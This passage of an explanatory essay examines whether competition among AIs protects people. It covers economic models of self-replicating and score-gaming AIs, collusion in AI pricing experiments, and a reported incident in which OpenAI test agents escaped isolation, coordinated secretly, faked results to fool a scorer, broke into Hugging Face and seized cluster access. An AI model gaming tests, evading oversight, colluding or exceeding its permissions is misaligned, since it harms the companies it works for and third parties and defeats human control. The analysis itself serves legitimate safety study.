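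Late in the debate, Hanson said the main disagreement was whether growth would be local, that is, confined to one project. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content that developers can share, the whole industry may grow very fast without any project getting far ahead, but if improvement depends on a few deep insights into design, whoever finds them first may win. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough to take over the world, and he had seen no evidence of such a series of insights in AI research.

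He also said that a winner's lead grows when earlier success brings more resources for the next round, or when the first to seize a resource can easily defend it. He said the lead shrinks when competitors buy inputs from one another, share technical standards, own shares in each other or leak information. Yudkowsky added that an AI might take over poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

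By late 2026, the leading developers' models had similar scores on public tests. On 1 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), 5 points above the best models from OpenAI and xAI. Eight days later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched that score at about 40 per cent of the cost per task, Artificial Analysis reported.

The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones in 2026.

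So far, this pattern fits Hanson's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. It does not refute Yudkowsky, because he predicted explosive growth only above a threshold that AI may not have reached. Developers also use unreleased models internally, so public scores may understate a lead. And scores measure performance on a set of tasks, not the ability to defeat a rival.

Whether a lag of a few months could be decisive depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubled every year, a developer four months ahead would have a system about 1.26 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubled every month, the system would be 16 times as capable, and if it doubled every week, more than 100,000 times. Hanson himself guessed that an economy run by machine minds might double every week to every month. If progress became that fast, rivals would have to copy one another within days to keep one another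 in check.

A better test would therefore be whether the leader's AI speeds up its research more than its rivals' AIs speed up theirs. Outsiders can hardly measure this. METR, an independent evaluator, assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. Globaia's summary describes the result as a subjective estimate for one company, and notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because that evidence could help other developers. Such secrecy also weakens one of the forces Hanson expected to keep competitors close.

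Yudkowsky thought Hanson had overlooked a more serious weakness. It is much easier to argue that AIs will keep pace with one another than that people will keep pace with AIs. If AIs as a group left people far behind and did not care about them, he wrote, excluding people from the legal system would be "a trivial coordination problem". Hanson answered, much as Assadi later would, that AIs could not easily exterminate people without endangering the institutions that keep the peace among AIs. The selective expropriations in Nazi Germany and the United States give some reason to doubt his answer.

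## Competition for profit: the models of Ely and Szentes and of Pinter

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about AIs that compete for power. Companies that use AI also compete for customers, and this competition might keep AIs useful without conflict. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a month for an AI whose work brings in $120,000. If the AI starts spending a quarter of its time on its own project, it brings in only $90,000, and the company loses $10,000 a month. The owner will replace the AI or eventually go out of business, and the AI loses its funding either way.

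*The Selfish Machine*, a paper on AI and natural selection, puts this hope in evolutionary terms. Buyers are intelligent and plan ahead, so they can choose AIs for traits such as docility and obedience, much as people did when domesticating animals. Even a ruthlessly competitive market might therefore not favour selfish AIs. The paper does not extend this argument to superintelligent AIs that reproduce without human supervision, which it treats as a grave danger.

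The hope holds only if buyers can tell useful AIs from wasteful ones and the waste hurts the company responsible more than it hurts everyone else. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies what happens when buyers can tell the difference almost perfectly. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies AIs whose waste endangers other companies too.

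### Machines that make machines

Ely and Szentes describe an economy in which machines and electricity produce output, and each unit of output can be either a new machine or a unit of consumption goods. The supply of electricity is fixed, and machines last one period. In a simple case, *H* machines and *E* units of electricity produce 4*HE* / (*H* + *E*) units of output. With 100 units of electricity, 100 machines produce 200 units. Half of this replaces the machines, and people consume the other 100 units. Any other number of machines would leave people with less.

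Each machine runs software that divides the machine's output between new machines and consumption goods. Ely and Szentes represent the software by a number *h*. The machine first makes *h* new machines, then turns the rest of its output into consumption goods. Standard software has an *h* of 1, so each machine replaces itself exactly. Every new machine runs a copy of the software on the machine that made it. People cannot change this software, but companies control the electricity and can switch a machine off.

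An error in copying might produce a mutant with an *h* of 1.1, which would make 1.1 machines and 0.9 units of consumption goods instead of one of each. If one machine in a million were like this, and companies gave it the same electricity as the others, its descendants would be as numerous as the standard machines after about 145 generations. The mutant becomes common because it leaves more copies, as a gene does. It doesn't need to be cleverer than people, to want anything or to cooperate with other machines.

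If buyers can read the software, each kind of machine has its own market, and prices can stop this. Ely and Szentes show that the efficient outcome can then be stable. Suppose everybody expects machines with an *h* above 1 to sell for nothing. A company that ran the mutant would earn 0.9 from its consumption goods and nothing from the copies, but would pay 1 for electricity. It would lose 0.1, so it would leave the mutant switched off.

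Readable software keeps the mutants from spreading only if buyers are also willing to pay less for machines that copy themselves too much. If every machine sold for 1 regardless of its software, the mutant's extra copies would earn the company as much as the consumption goods they replaced. The company would then have no reason to cut the power, and the mutants would spread.

### Why the penalty shrinks faster than the advantage

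Ely and Szentes think the realistic case is one where nobody can predict an AI's behaviour from its code but buyers have some evidence of its performance. In their model, buyers see a signal for each machine equal to the number of machines its maker produced, plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. A standard machine makes one copy, so its signal always falls between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. In equilibrium, buyers expect every machine to be standard and treat all signals in that range alike. Only a signal above 1 + *a* can expose a mutant that makes too many copies.

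Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the error is no more than *x*. A mutant that makes *h* copies then escapes notice with probability *G*(1 + *a* − *h*). Ely and Szentes assume the worst case for the mutant, in which exposure leads to the destruction of all its copies. Even so, its numbers change in each generation by a factor of at least:

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

When *h* is 1, this factor is also 1. If *h* rises slightly, the number of copies rises in proportion, but the chance of escaping notice hardly falls. This is because Ely and Szentes assume that the likelihood of an error declines smoothly to zero at the edge of the range, and only a rare, nearly maximal error would expose a mutant that deviates slightly.

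For example, suppose errors can be as large as 0.1 and their likelihood falls in a straight line from the middle of the range to zero at the edges. A mutant that makes 1 + *ε* copies then has a 50*ε*² chance of being exposed.

| Extra copies | Chance of exposure | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 |

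Halving the deviation halves the mutant's advantage but divides its chance of exposure by four, so below some size of deviation the advantage is always larger than the expected penalty. More accurate signals lower that size, but smaller deviations still succeed. If errors could be no larger than 0.01, a mutant that made 0.01 per cent more copies would still spread.

Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome is unstable unless the signals are perfectly accurate. In the only stable equilibrium, machines produce only machines. In the example, 300 machines would use the 100 units of electricity to make 300 replacements. Total output would be 50 per cent higher than before, but people would consume none of it.

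No mutant can grow in number in this equilibrium, because each machine gets only enough electricity to make one other machine. A company that discovered a standard machine could give it extra power and sell the consumption goods it produced, but the machine would still make only one copy of itself, so machines like it would never become common.

This outcome arises without anyone breaking a law or taking another's property. People still own all the companies and electricity, but these are worthless, because machines sell for nothing and more electricity would only be used to make more machines. Assadi's argument does not apply here, since it concerns AIs that might seize what people own. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call the result a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, which holds that a competitive equilibrium leaves no way to make one person better off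 without making another worse off. The theorem requires a separate price for everything that matters, but in this economy a standard machine and a slight mutant usually sell for the same price.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Cowen posted the paper on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in October 2023, five months after he had asked for a model. In the post, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that "we finally have a model of some of these claims" and suggested three changes.

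First, Cowen thought that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. The fixed supply of electricity already does this in the example, where it stops the machines at 300. But 300 machines leave nothing for people, so limiting the number of machines would not be enough to protect them. He also suggested that mutants might reproduce at the expense of other kinds of machine instead of people. The model cannot show this because all its machines do the same work.

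Cowen's other suggestion was to let people offer machines a wider range of contracts. As he understood the draft, people who detected a mutant could only destroy it. In the January 2024 version, they can also pay less for suspect machines or give them less power. But no contract could influence these machines, because each follows a fixed rule and has no preferences. Studying an AI that responds to incentives would require a different model, such as Pinter's.

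The proof also depends on Ely and Szentes's assumption that the largest errors are the rarest, as they are in many real measurements. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were instead equally likely, a mutant that made 1 per cent more copies would have a 5 per cent chance of exposure. If buyers destroyed the copies they caught, the mutant's numbers would then shrink by about 4 per cent in each generation.

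Buyers could also scrap machines that they only suspected of being mutants. In the example with straight-line errors, suppose they scrapped every machine with a signal above 1.05. They would lose 12.5 per cent of the standard machines and 18 per cent of the copies from a mutant that made 1 per cent too many, so these mutants would decline by about 5 per cent per generation relative to standard machines. The standard machines would have to make about 14 per cent more copies to replace those scrapped by mistake. A single company would have little reason to bear that expense as long as it could sell a mutant's extra copies at the full price, so a regulator might have to impose the rule.

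The size of the mutation also affects how long people would have to respond. At half a per cent a generation, a mutant that began as one machine in a million would need about 2,800 generations to become common. That is more than 230 years if a generation lasts a month, but less than eight years if it lasts a day.

The model's weakest assumption, at least for present AI, is that each machine passes on its own software. A company that buys a computer can erase its software and install a standard program from a master copy. A machine that made too many computers would then waste resources without spreading its own software. This safeguard would fail if AIs helped to write the master copy, and Ely and Szentes mention the use of AI in training AI as a present-day example of what they have in mind. The model is therefore more relevant to companies that let AIs build their successors than to those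 that only use AI.

Biologists have reached a similar view of imperfect control. In a study described by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in Hungary, they warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that escape the control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They accept that breeding has made domestic animals easier to control. But AI developers select for intelligence, and the biologists expect this to make deception and escape more likely.

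Selection can also work in people's favour. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), people reward AIs that act in line with human interests. Let *c* be what aligned behaviour costs an AI, *B* the reward people offer, and *r* a measure of how strongly the rewards favour aligned AIs over others. In normal times, aligned AIs reproduce faster when:

*rB* > *c*

If *r* is 0.8, the reward must be more than 1.25 times the cost. If people can't tell the two kinds of AI apart, *r* is zero and no reward is large enough. People can also restore more copies of aligned AIs after a disaster, so alignment may survive even if it is a disadvantage at other times.

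Aligned and self-directed actions are clearly different in this model, whereas the mutants that defeat the market in Ely and Szentes's model differ only slightly from the standard. Even so, an AI lineage that mixes the two kinds of action can outgrow one that takes only one kind. Selection may therefore favour AIs that are aligned only part of the time.

### Useful work or a better score

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, leaves out reproduction and gives the AI preferences. Each company lets an AI use some computing capacity. The AI puts an amount *a* into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score. For instance, it might pass a software test without solving the underlying problem. The AI values both the score and the company's expected profit, while the company's owner cares only about profit. The owner knows what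 the AI values but cannot control how it uses the capacity.

Each additional unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before. The AI diverts capacity until another unit would cost as much in profit as it would add to the score:

*m* × *γY* / *a* = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*)

Here *Y* is the economy's output, and *γ* is the percentage by which output rises when useful AI work rises by 1 per cent. The symbol *ψ* is the weight the AI gives to the score, and *b*₀ determines how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. People expect to keep a fraction *m* of their income after allowing for possible disasters. If *m* is 1, they expect to lose nothing to disasters.

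Competition restrains the AI through wages. When AIs throughout the economy divert capacity from useful work, workers have less AI help, and companies want to hire fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until companies hire them all. Lower wages make the useful work that AIs still do more profitable, which gives an AI that values profit more reason to do it.

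Suppose that *γ* is 0.2 and that workers receive 40 per cent of output. If useful AI work falls by half, output and wages fall by about 13 per cent. Another unit of useful capacity would then be worth 59 per cent more than before at the old wage, and 74 per cent more at the new, lower wage. Most of the restraint here comes from the scarcity of useful work, and the rest from the fall in wages.

A misaligned AI may therefore divert nothing. In Pinter's main example, each AI will do only useful work if no other AI diverts anything and *ψ* is at most 0.020. It would like a better score, but not enough to give up the profit. This protection weakens as AI becomes abundant. With ten times the AI capacity and the same number of workers, the limit falls to about 0.003, because one more unit of useful work is worth much less.

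Automation can reduce diversion. In a variant of the model, Pinter lowers labour's share of the work from 65 to 55 per cent while holding AI capacity fixed. Diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of capacity because useful AI work pays better when AI can replace people in more tasks. Wages also fall, by 11 per cent. If companies responded by installing more AI, diversion could rise again.

### How shared risk creates a bad equilibrium

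Pinter also assumes that diversion can harm everyone. An AI's unauthorised actions may damage other companies, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A failure may also spread through shared systems. The more capacity AIs divert in total, the more likely it is that a common loss destroys part of the economy's output.

This risk makes wages less effective at restraining the AIs. A loss would reduce the company's profit but not the score, because the AI gets credit for passing a test even if the company later loses the income. An AI that expects a disaster therefore expects to gain less from useful work, and diverts more. That makes the disaster more likely and gives every other AI the same reason to divert. The feedback would disappear if the loss reduced the score in the same proportion as profit.

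In Pinter's example, a common loss destroys 99 per cent of output and *ψ* is 0.023. With these values, the same economy has three possible equilibria. The last two columns show amounts relative to output with no diversion.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss | Expected human consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.66 | 0.015 |

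The AIs have the same aims in all three and differ only in what they expect. If each expects the others to divert little, useful work is worthwhile and they divert 3 per cent. If each expects the others to divert a lot, profits hardly matter and they divert 87 per cent. The AIs don't have to communicate with one another for this to happen. Similarly, in a bank run, each depositor withdraws money because they expect the others to.

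The middle equilibrium is unlikely to last. If the AIs expected slightly less diversion than 35 per cent, they would divert less than they expected, and repeated adjustments would take them to the good equilibrium. Slightly higher expectations would take them to the bad one.

The bad equilibrium becomes possible when *ψ* reaches about 0.017, but a good equilibrium also exists until *ψ* passes about 0.027. A small increase in misalignment could therefore cause a sudden collapse in useful work. If AIs then expected each period's diversion to continue into the next, *ψ* would have to fall below about 0.017 before they returned to useful work.

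The economy has only one equilibrium if diversion raises the risk slowly enough, or if people would keep enough of their income after a loss. With *A* for total capacity, *ρ* for the fraction of income that people would keep and *ξ* for how strongly diversion raises the risk, a sufficient condition is:

*ξ*(1 − *ρ*)(*A* + *b*₀) / (4(1 − *γ*)) < 1

In the example, the left side is about 1.7.

Owners can also invest too much in AI, because each ignores how their investment affects wages and the shared risk. In one of Pinter's examples, they install a capacity of 1, though 0.86 would be best for people. But with two industries, less AI is not always better. More AI in device production can make software relatively scarce and expensive, and the higher price draws software AIs back to useful work. In Pinter's two-industry example, a small charge on AI capacity helps people if it falls on one industry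 and harms them if it falls on the other.

Companies can pay for better checks on their AIs, such as hidden tests. When every company checks more, AIs do more useful work. This raises wages, which reduces the AIs' incentive to do that work. The benefit of more checking may not cover the expense, but Pinter finds that moving a little spending from AI capacity to checking makes people better off.

### One controller for many AIs

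In the analysis so far, each AI is too small to affect wages or the overall risk. Pinter also considers a controller that directs the AIs at many companies, for example through a shared provider. Such a controller takes into account that diversion lowers its companies' wage bills, which makes diversion more attractive, but also that it exposes all of them to disaster, which makes it less so.

Either effect can be much larger than the other. In the example with three equilibria, a single controller of every company would divert nothing, because the danger to its own profits would be too great. When the risk is low, a single controller would divert more than separate AIs. With parameter values that Pinter obtained from one AI model, it would divert about 45 per cent of capacity, compared with 2 per cent for separate AIs. Most of the lost output would come out of wages, which the controller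 does not value. Wages therefore restrain AIs only when the AIs act separately. AIs acting together would hold back only if they feared a common disaster enough to avoid it for their own reasons.

### Parameter values from AI models

To see which equilibrium is plausible, Pinter asked four AI models for estimates: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each gave three assessments of 10,000 imaginary software companies over one year. Pinter asked how much the AIs at these companies would value the proxy score, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10 per cent of their capacity, and how much income people would keep after such a loss.

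For the first question, most of the models estimated how much capacity AIs would divert if there were no common risk. Their central estimates ranged from 1 to 6.5 per cent. Their estimates for the chance of a common loss were 0.5 to 2.5 per cent, and for the share of income people would keep, 80 to 90 per cent. With these values, the economy has only one equilibrium, in which AIs divert 1.0 to 6.6 per cent of capacity and the chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. The feedback from shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

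The exercise is weak evidence that AI is safe. As Pinter acknowledges, the low rate of diversion is mostly an input. The model adds only the finding that shared risk would not increase it much. The inputs came from AI systems, whose own behaviour is part of what is in doubt, and a misaligned system would have reason to make AI look harmless. Even honest answers would be guesses, since the systems had no data on how much capacity AIs divert. The twelve answers are also not independent, because they came from only four AI systems, and Pinter could not verify which exact versions produced them.

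Some of the models' answers were less optimistic. They also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply chances of a common loss of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter found an economy with three equilibria by combining values from within the ranges that one response gave, although no model had proposed that combination. The estimates also hold AI capabilities fixed for the year, so they provide little evidence about a superintelligence. Pinter suggests measuring how much capacity AI systems actually divert, and how this changes with prices and reward rules.

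### Why the two models differ in tone

| | Ely and Szentes | Pinter |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI wants | Nothing; it follows a fixed rule | Company profit and a proxy score |
| What companies know | A noisy signal of how many machines it makes | Its aims, though they cannot control its choices |
| Whether AIs reproduce | Yes, with their own software | No |
| What prices can change | Which machines companies run | What each AI chooses to do |
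| Stable outcome for people | No consumption | High consumption, low consumption, or either |

Much of Pinter's relative optimism comes from assuming that the AI values profit. Falling wages make useful work more profitable, but an AI that cared only about its score would divert all its capacity whatever the wage. Pinter suggests that an AI might value profit because the company's revenue pays for its computing, which is plausible for an AI that depends on its employer. But then the market restrains only AIs that are already partly aligned, so it can't replace the work of aligning them.

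In Ely and Szentes's model, companies could prevent the disaster if they could read the software perfectly and priced it accordingly. Pinter's owners already know exactly what their AIs value, but they still lose capacity because they can't enforce its proper use. Better tests would therefore help with the first problem, while the second calls for control over what an AI does with its resources, or a score that is harder to raise without doing the work.

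People keep important powers in both models. In one, they own the electricity and can unplug machines, and in the other, they hire the workers and decide how much AI to install. Chassang (2026) points out in *Interactive Alignment* that humans remain in charge in Ely and Szentes's economy, whereas Chassang's own model removes human control. In the worst equilibrium, people could restore their consumption for a time if they all agreed to switch the machines off and start again with standard ones. But individual companies, which take prices as given, have no reason to do so.

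The models differ most in how they treat reproduction. A slight misalignment does little damage in Pinter's good equilibrium, because *ψ* never changes and an AI that diverts more cannot become more common. Ely and Szentes let even the smallest difference accumulate over generations, and their conclusion is bleak even though their AIs have no hostile aims. Real AI companies may fall between the two models, since they choose which systems to copy but base that choice partly on test scores. If this selected for AIs that put more weight on scores, *ψ* would rise from one generation to the next. In Pinter's example, an 18 per cent increase from 0.023 would be enough to eliminate the good equilibrium.

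## Coordination among AIs: pricing experiments, the Hugging Face break-in and Chassang's simulation

Wages restrain the AIs in Pinter's model only while they act separately, and other arguments that having many AIs protects people have the same weakness. In Assadi's and Hanson's arguments and one of Thompson's games, the AIs need not care about people. They refrain from exploiting them because other AIs might retaliate or draw those people away. If the AIs coordinated, they would no longer have that reason.

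Similarly, petrol station owners can agree to raise prices without their customers' consent. Price-fixing is much less harmful than takeover, but economists know a lot about when it succeeds, and researchers can study it in experiments with AI systems.

### Copies of one model

A thousand AIs may act as far fewer than a thousand independent parties. In the steel and land example with two AIs, each had 2.5 under peaceful trade and 5 after a joint attack, while an AI that attacked alone lost everything. Attacking therefore has a higher expected value than trading only if the other AI is more than 50 per cent likely to join in. An AI that knew little about the other would probably not risk it. But a copy of the same model with the same information will tend to make the same choice, so an AI inclined to attack can treat its own inclination as evidence that its copy will attack too. If the two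 choose alike 95 per cent of the time, attacking yields an average of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, compared with 2.5 from peaceful trade.

Larger numbers of AIs protect people more when the AIs differ. If an attack needs ten AIs, and each joins independently with a probability of 0.9, an attacker has a 39 per cent chance that all nine partners will take part. If the ten are copies of one model, that chance could be nearly as high as with two copies. Similarity between copies can also protect people, because if training makes a model refuse to attack, its copies will probably refuse too. But the developer is then relying on the same disposition in every copy, and a single flaw could affect them all at once.

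Copies of an AI do not necessarily share interests. Two copies have no conflict if both want as many paperclips as possible in the world, whoever makes them, but copies that set prices for competing companies have conflicting instructions. *Position* (2026), a conference paper on AI and competition law, questions whether companies' decisions are independent when the companies delegate them to the same AI, or to similar AIs trained on similar data.

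### Why cartels break down

A cartel is a group of sellers who keep prices high together. Each member would like the others to charge the high price while it charges slightly less and takes their customers. Most recent pricing experiments use a market from a 2020 study by the economist Emilio Calvano and his coauthors. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives settings for this market, in which two companies sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Those settings imply that both companies charge about 1.47 if each charges what is best for it given the other's price. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92.

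| Prices | Company A's profit | Company B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

Company A gains about 7 in the period when it undercuts B. If B responds by charging 1.47 from then on, A loses about 11 in every later period. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable for A if its discount factor is above about 0.4. With five companies instead of two, the threshold rises to about 0.6, because each has more customers to win by undercutting.

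This assumes that B knows what happened. Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, recounts the economist George Stigler's view that the main difficulty for a cartel is detecting secret price cuts. A company whose sales fall may not know whether a rival has cheated or customers are buying less. Maymin argues that telling these apart in complicated markets can take more computation than companies can manage, and that AI will make cartels easier to sustain by helping companies do it. He adds that making markets more transparent, which regulators usually think helps buyers, also helps cartel members catch cheats.

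Cartels also have to agree on one of many possible high prices, keep out new competitors and avoid prosecution. Several of these obstacles might be smaller for AIs planning to dispossess people. A long-lived AI may be patient, copies may agree on a plan easily, and AIs might be able to inspect one another's records. New competitors would still be an obstacle as long as people could build other AIs. The threat of prosecution would deter AIs only while people could carry it out.

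A seizure of power also differs from a cartel because it may need cooperation only once, whereas a cartel's members have to resist the temptation to cheat in every period. But before the AIs acted, one of them could report the plot to people in return for a reward or protection. It would do so only if it valued that offer more than its share of the proceeds and believed that people could keep their promise.

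### Pricing experiments

Calvano and his coauthors used Q-learning, a method in which a program starts by choosing more or less at random and gradually learns which choices work best in each situation. Their pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and to punish price cuts and reward a return to high prices. Nobody had told them to do this, and they could communicate only through prices. Economists call this tacit collusion. A company might hesitate to use such a program because it would lose money while the program learned.

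Language models start out knowing something about pricing. In a 2024 study by Fish and coauthors, agents based on GPT-4 reached high prices when they could keep notes from one round to the next. Later experiments mostly follow this design, in which each agent sees past prices and its own sales and profit every period, then sets a new price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* first checks that a model can price well as a monopolist, since a model that can't might charge a high price by mistake. It then compares prices over the last 50 periods with the competitive and monopoly prices.

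The experiments vary the wording of the agents' instructions. One version tells agents to avoid anything that would reduce profitability, while another encourages them to explore and mentions that undercutting a rival can increase sales. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) labels two such wordings "collusive" and "competitive", and tests pairs of GPT-4o agents with them in three runs of 300 rounds.

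*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports how much patient language-model agents raised prices as the number of sellers grew:

| Sellers | Increase in price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

The larger increase with three sellers may partly reflect a lower starting point, because adding a seller usually reduces the competitive price. With four or five sellers, collusion was much weaker, as cartel theory predicts. Mixing kinds of AI reduced collusion even more. When language-model agents competed with Q-learning programs, they did not reach sustained collusion within 1,000 periods, apparently because the programs could not interpret the agents' attempts to cooperate through prices. This supports the idea that people are safer among several different AIs than among many copies of one, although rival developers' language models may resemble each other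 more than they resemble a Q-learning program.

Older pricing algorithms tend towards the competitive price when products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer, as with the petrol stations. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) is less reassuring. It finds that language-model agents can keep prices high even in these markets, depending on how companies deploy them and which rivals they face. The paper avoids the word "collusion" because of the term's legal meaning.

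In the experiments for *Position*, agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, tended to collude even when instructed not to. The researchers could push these agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition without another language model detecting any difference in their written reasoning. Reading AIs' reasoning may therefore not reveal that they are cooperating. The researchers had some early success in steering agents towards competitive prices, and recommend that regulators test how agents behave before companies use them.

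The most important simplification in these markets favours collusion. Every agent sees every price after each round, so the secret price cuts that worried Stigler cannot happen. *Position* replies to such criticism that real markets also have features that help sellers cooperate, such as predictable seasons and the same competitors year after year. Maymin cites a study from outside the laboratory that found prices above the competitive level at German petrol stations after they adopted pricing algorithms.

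The experiments show that AIs can reach a shared goal at other people's expense without making an agreement. The experiments are weaker evidence that AIs would act against the people who run them, because the agents were earning profits for their companies, as instructed.

AIs can also harm the same people when none of them would gain by cheating the others. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso 2026) simulates an online platform that ranks products, six sellers who write descriptions and bid for prominence, and an AI that shops for consumers but is biased towards products near the top of the list. When the platform and sellers both learned what paid best, consumers' benefit from their purchases fell by 37.1 per cent. It fell by 27 per cent when only the platform learned, and rose by 9.6 per cent when only the sellers did.

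The usual reasons cartels collapse do not apply here, because the platform and the sellers each gain by exploiting the shopping AI whatever the other does. The platform could still prevent most of the harm by ranking products at least partly on quality. The simulation used simple Q-learning programs as the learners and a formula in place of the shopping AI, so the percentages are not forecasts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

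Agents in the pricing experiments could signal only through prices. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to write to one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Several hundred of them then broke into Hugging Face.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each had to exploit a particular flaw in software and retrieve a secret code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent stuck on one of these discovered on 8 July that it could leave messages in a software store that other agents also used, and it asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

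OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first such message earlier, to 12 May, during training. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July after heavy use by agents caused an outage. The rebuild incidentally erased the agents' messages, but they had a new message board within days.

The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. They soon worked out how to obtain the secret codes by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had done it. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. An agent could have several motives, but for about 60 per cent the main one seemed to be understanding or reaching the scorer.

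OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted the codes they already had. Instead, hundreds of them kept working for days because they shared the same mistaken belief, and OpenAI says that none of this extra work improved their scores.

### How the agents worked together

Groups often fail to achieve a common aim because each member would rather leave the work to others. METR noticed no such free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and explicit exchanges of favours were rare. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances. One agent hesitated but gave in after another argued that it had little to lose, because it had already seen its code by cheating, and that the results could save hundreds of others.

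They also developed ways to organise themselves. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments. In a small sample of agents, about 30 per cent had received work from it, directly or through others. Agents appointed owners for shared projects and asked for vetoes before risky steps. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 began signing messages cryptographically. Signatures can prove which agent sent a message but not whether that agent will keep a promise, so they solve only part of the commitment problem.

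Coordination was imperfect. Agents overwrote one another's work, and some ignored requests to pause. One allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky plan. Others refused to take part on ethical grounds. But of 533 agents that had been using the message board before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. OpenAI describes one agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another posted its approval with a six-minute deadline. Agents could therefore weaken the restraint that others might have shown alone.

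About 95 per cent of the participants were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often understood messages that seemed too cryptic for an outsider, and METR thinks this may be because they were the same or similar models doing similar tasks. OpenAI also trains some agents to work in teams, and believes the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. The incident is therefore strong evidence that closely related AIs can start to cooperate without permission, but it provides little evidence about AIs from competing developers.

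The agents also had unusually little to compete over. If one passed its test, the others could still pass theirs, and a trick for fooling the scorer would help them all. Agents that had already spoiled their own chances gave up little by helping. Land, energy and computers are different, because what one AI takes another cannot have. The absence of free-riding here therefore does not show that AIs would divide the proceeds of a takeover peacefully.

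The agents also gained no lasting power, and they depended throughout on computers that people could switch off. Many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Other activity continued inside OpenAI, where agents gained administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. OpenAI later quarantined the internal model.

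The test conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had turned off some of its normal safeguards. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. METR's account has a weakness too, because its investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and some of the agents they were investigating were instances of that model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. At least 96 records contained faked results, but these were obvious small tests of a method for fooling the scorer.

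### Farmers that police one another

Chassang sees an early form of evolution in the break-in. Later agents built on ideas passed on by earlier ones, including the mistake about the scorer, though the agents did not make full copies of themselves. He uses his own model to examine whether cooperation among AIs could also benefit people, by shutting out AIs that stop sharing with humans.

In the model, AIs do all productive work. People write the AIs' first "constitution", a short list of principles, and have no control after that. Half of the AIs run barley farms and half run hops farms, and making beer takes both crops. In each round, every AI meets a partner that grows the other crop, reads a description of the partner's principles and decides whether to trade. If both agree, each gets some beer, sends part of it to people and invests the rest in expansion.

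Forty of the 100 farms die in each round and are replaced. Survivors keep their constitutions, and each new farm copies an existing one. Farms that invested more are more likely to be copied. A language model then revises every constitution using the farm's latest results, with a 25 per cent chance that it first rewrites one principle from scratch. Chassang chose these high rates to speed up evolution.

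Sharing puts a farm at a disadvantage, much as making consumption goods does for machines in Ely and Szentes's model. A farm that sends half its beer to people invests half as much as a selfish one. If all farms trade freely, two selfish farms alongside 98 that share half would become a majority in about 13 rounds, even if no more constitutions change.

Refusing to trade with selfish farms can reverse this. Let *u* be the fraction of farms that are selfish and *s* the share of beer that the others send to people. If the two kinds trade only among themselves, the sharing farms grow faster when:

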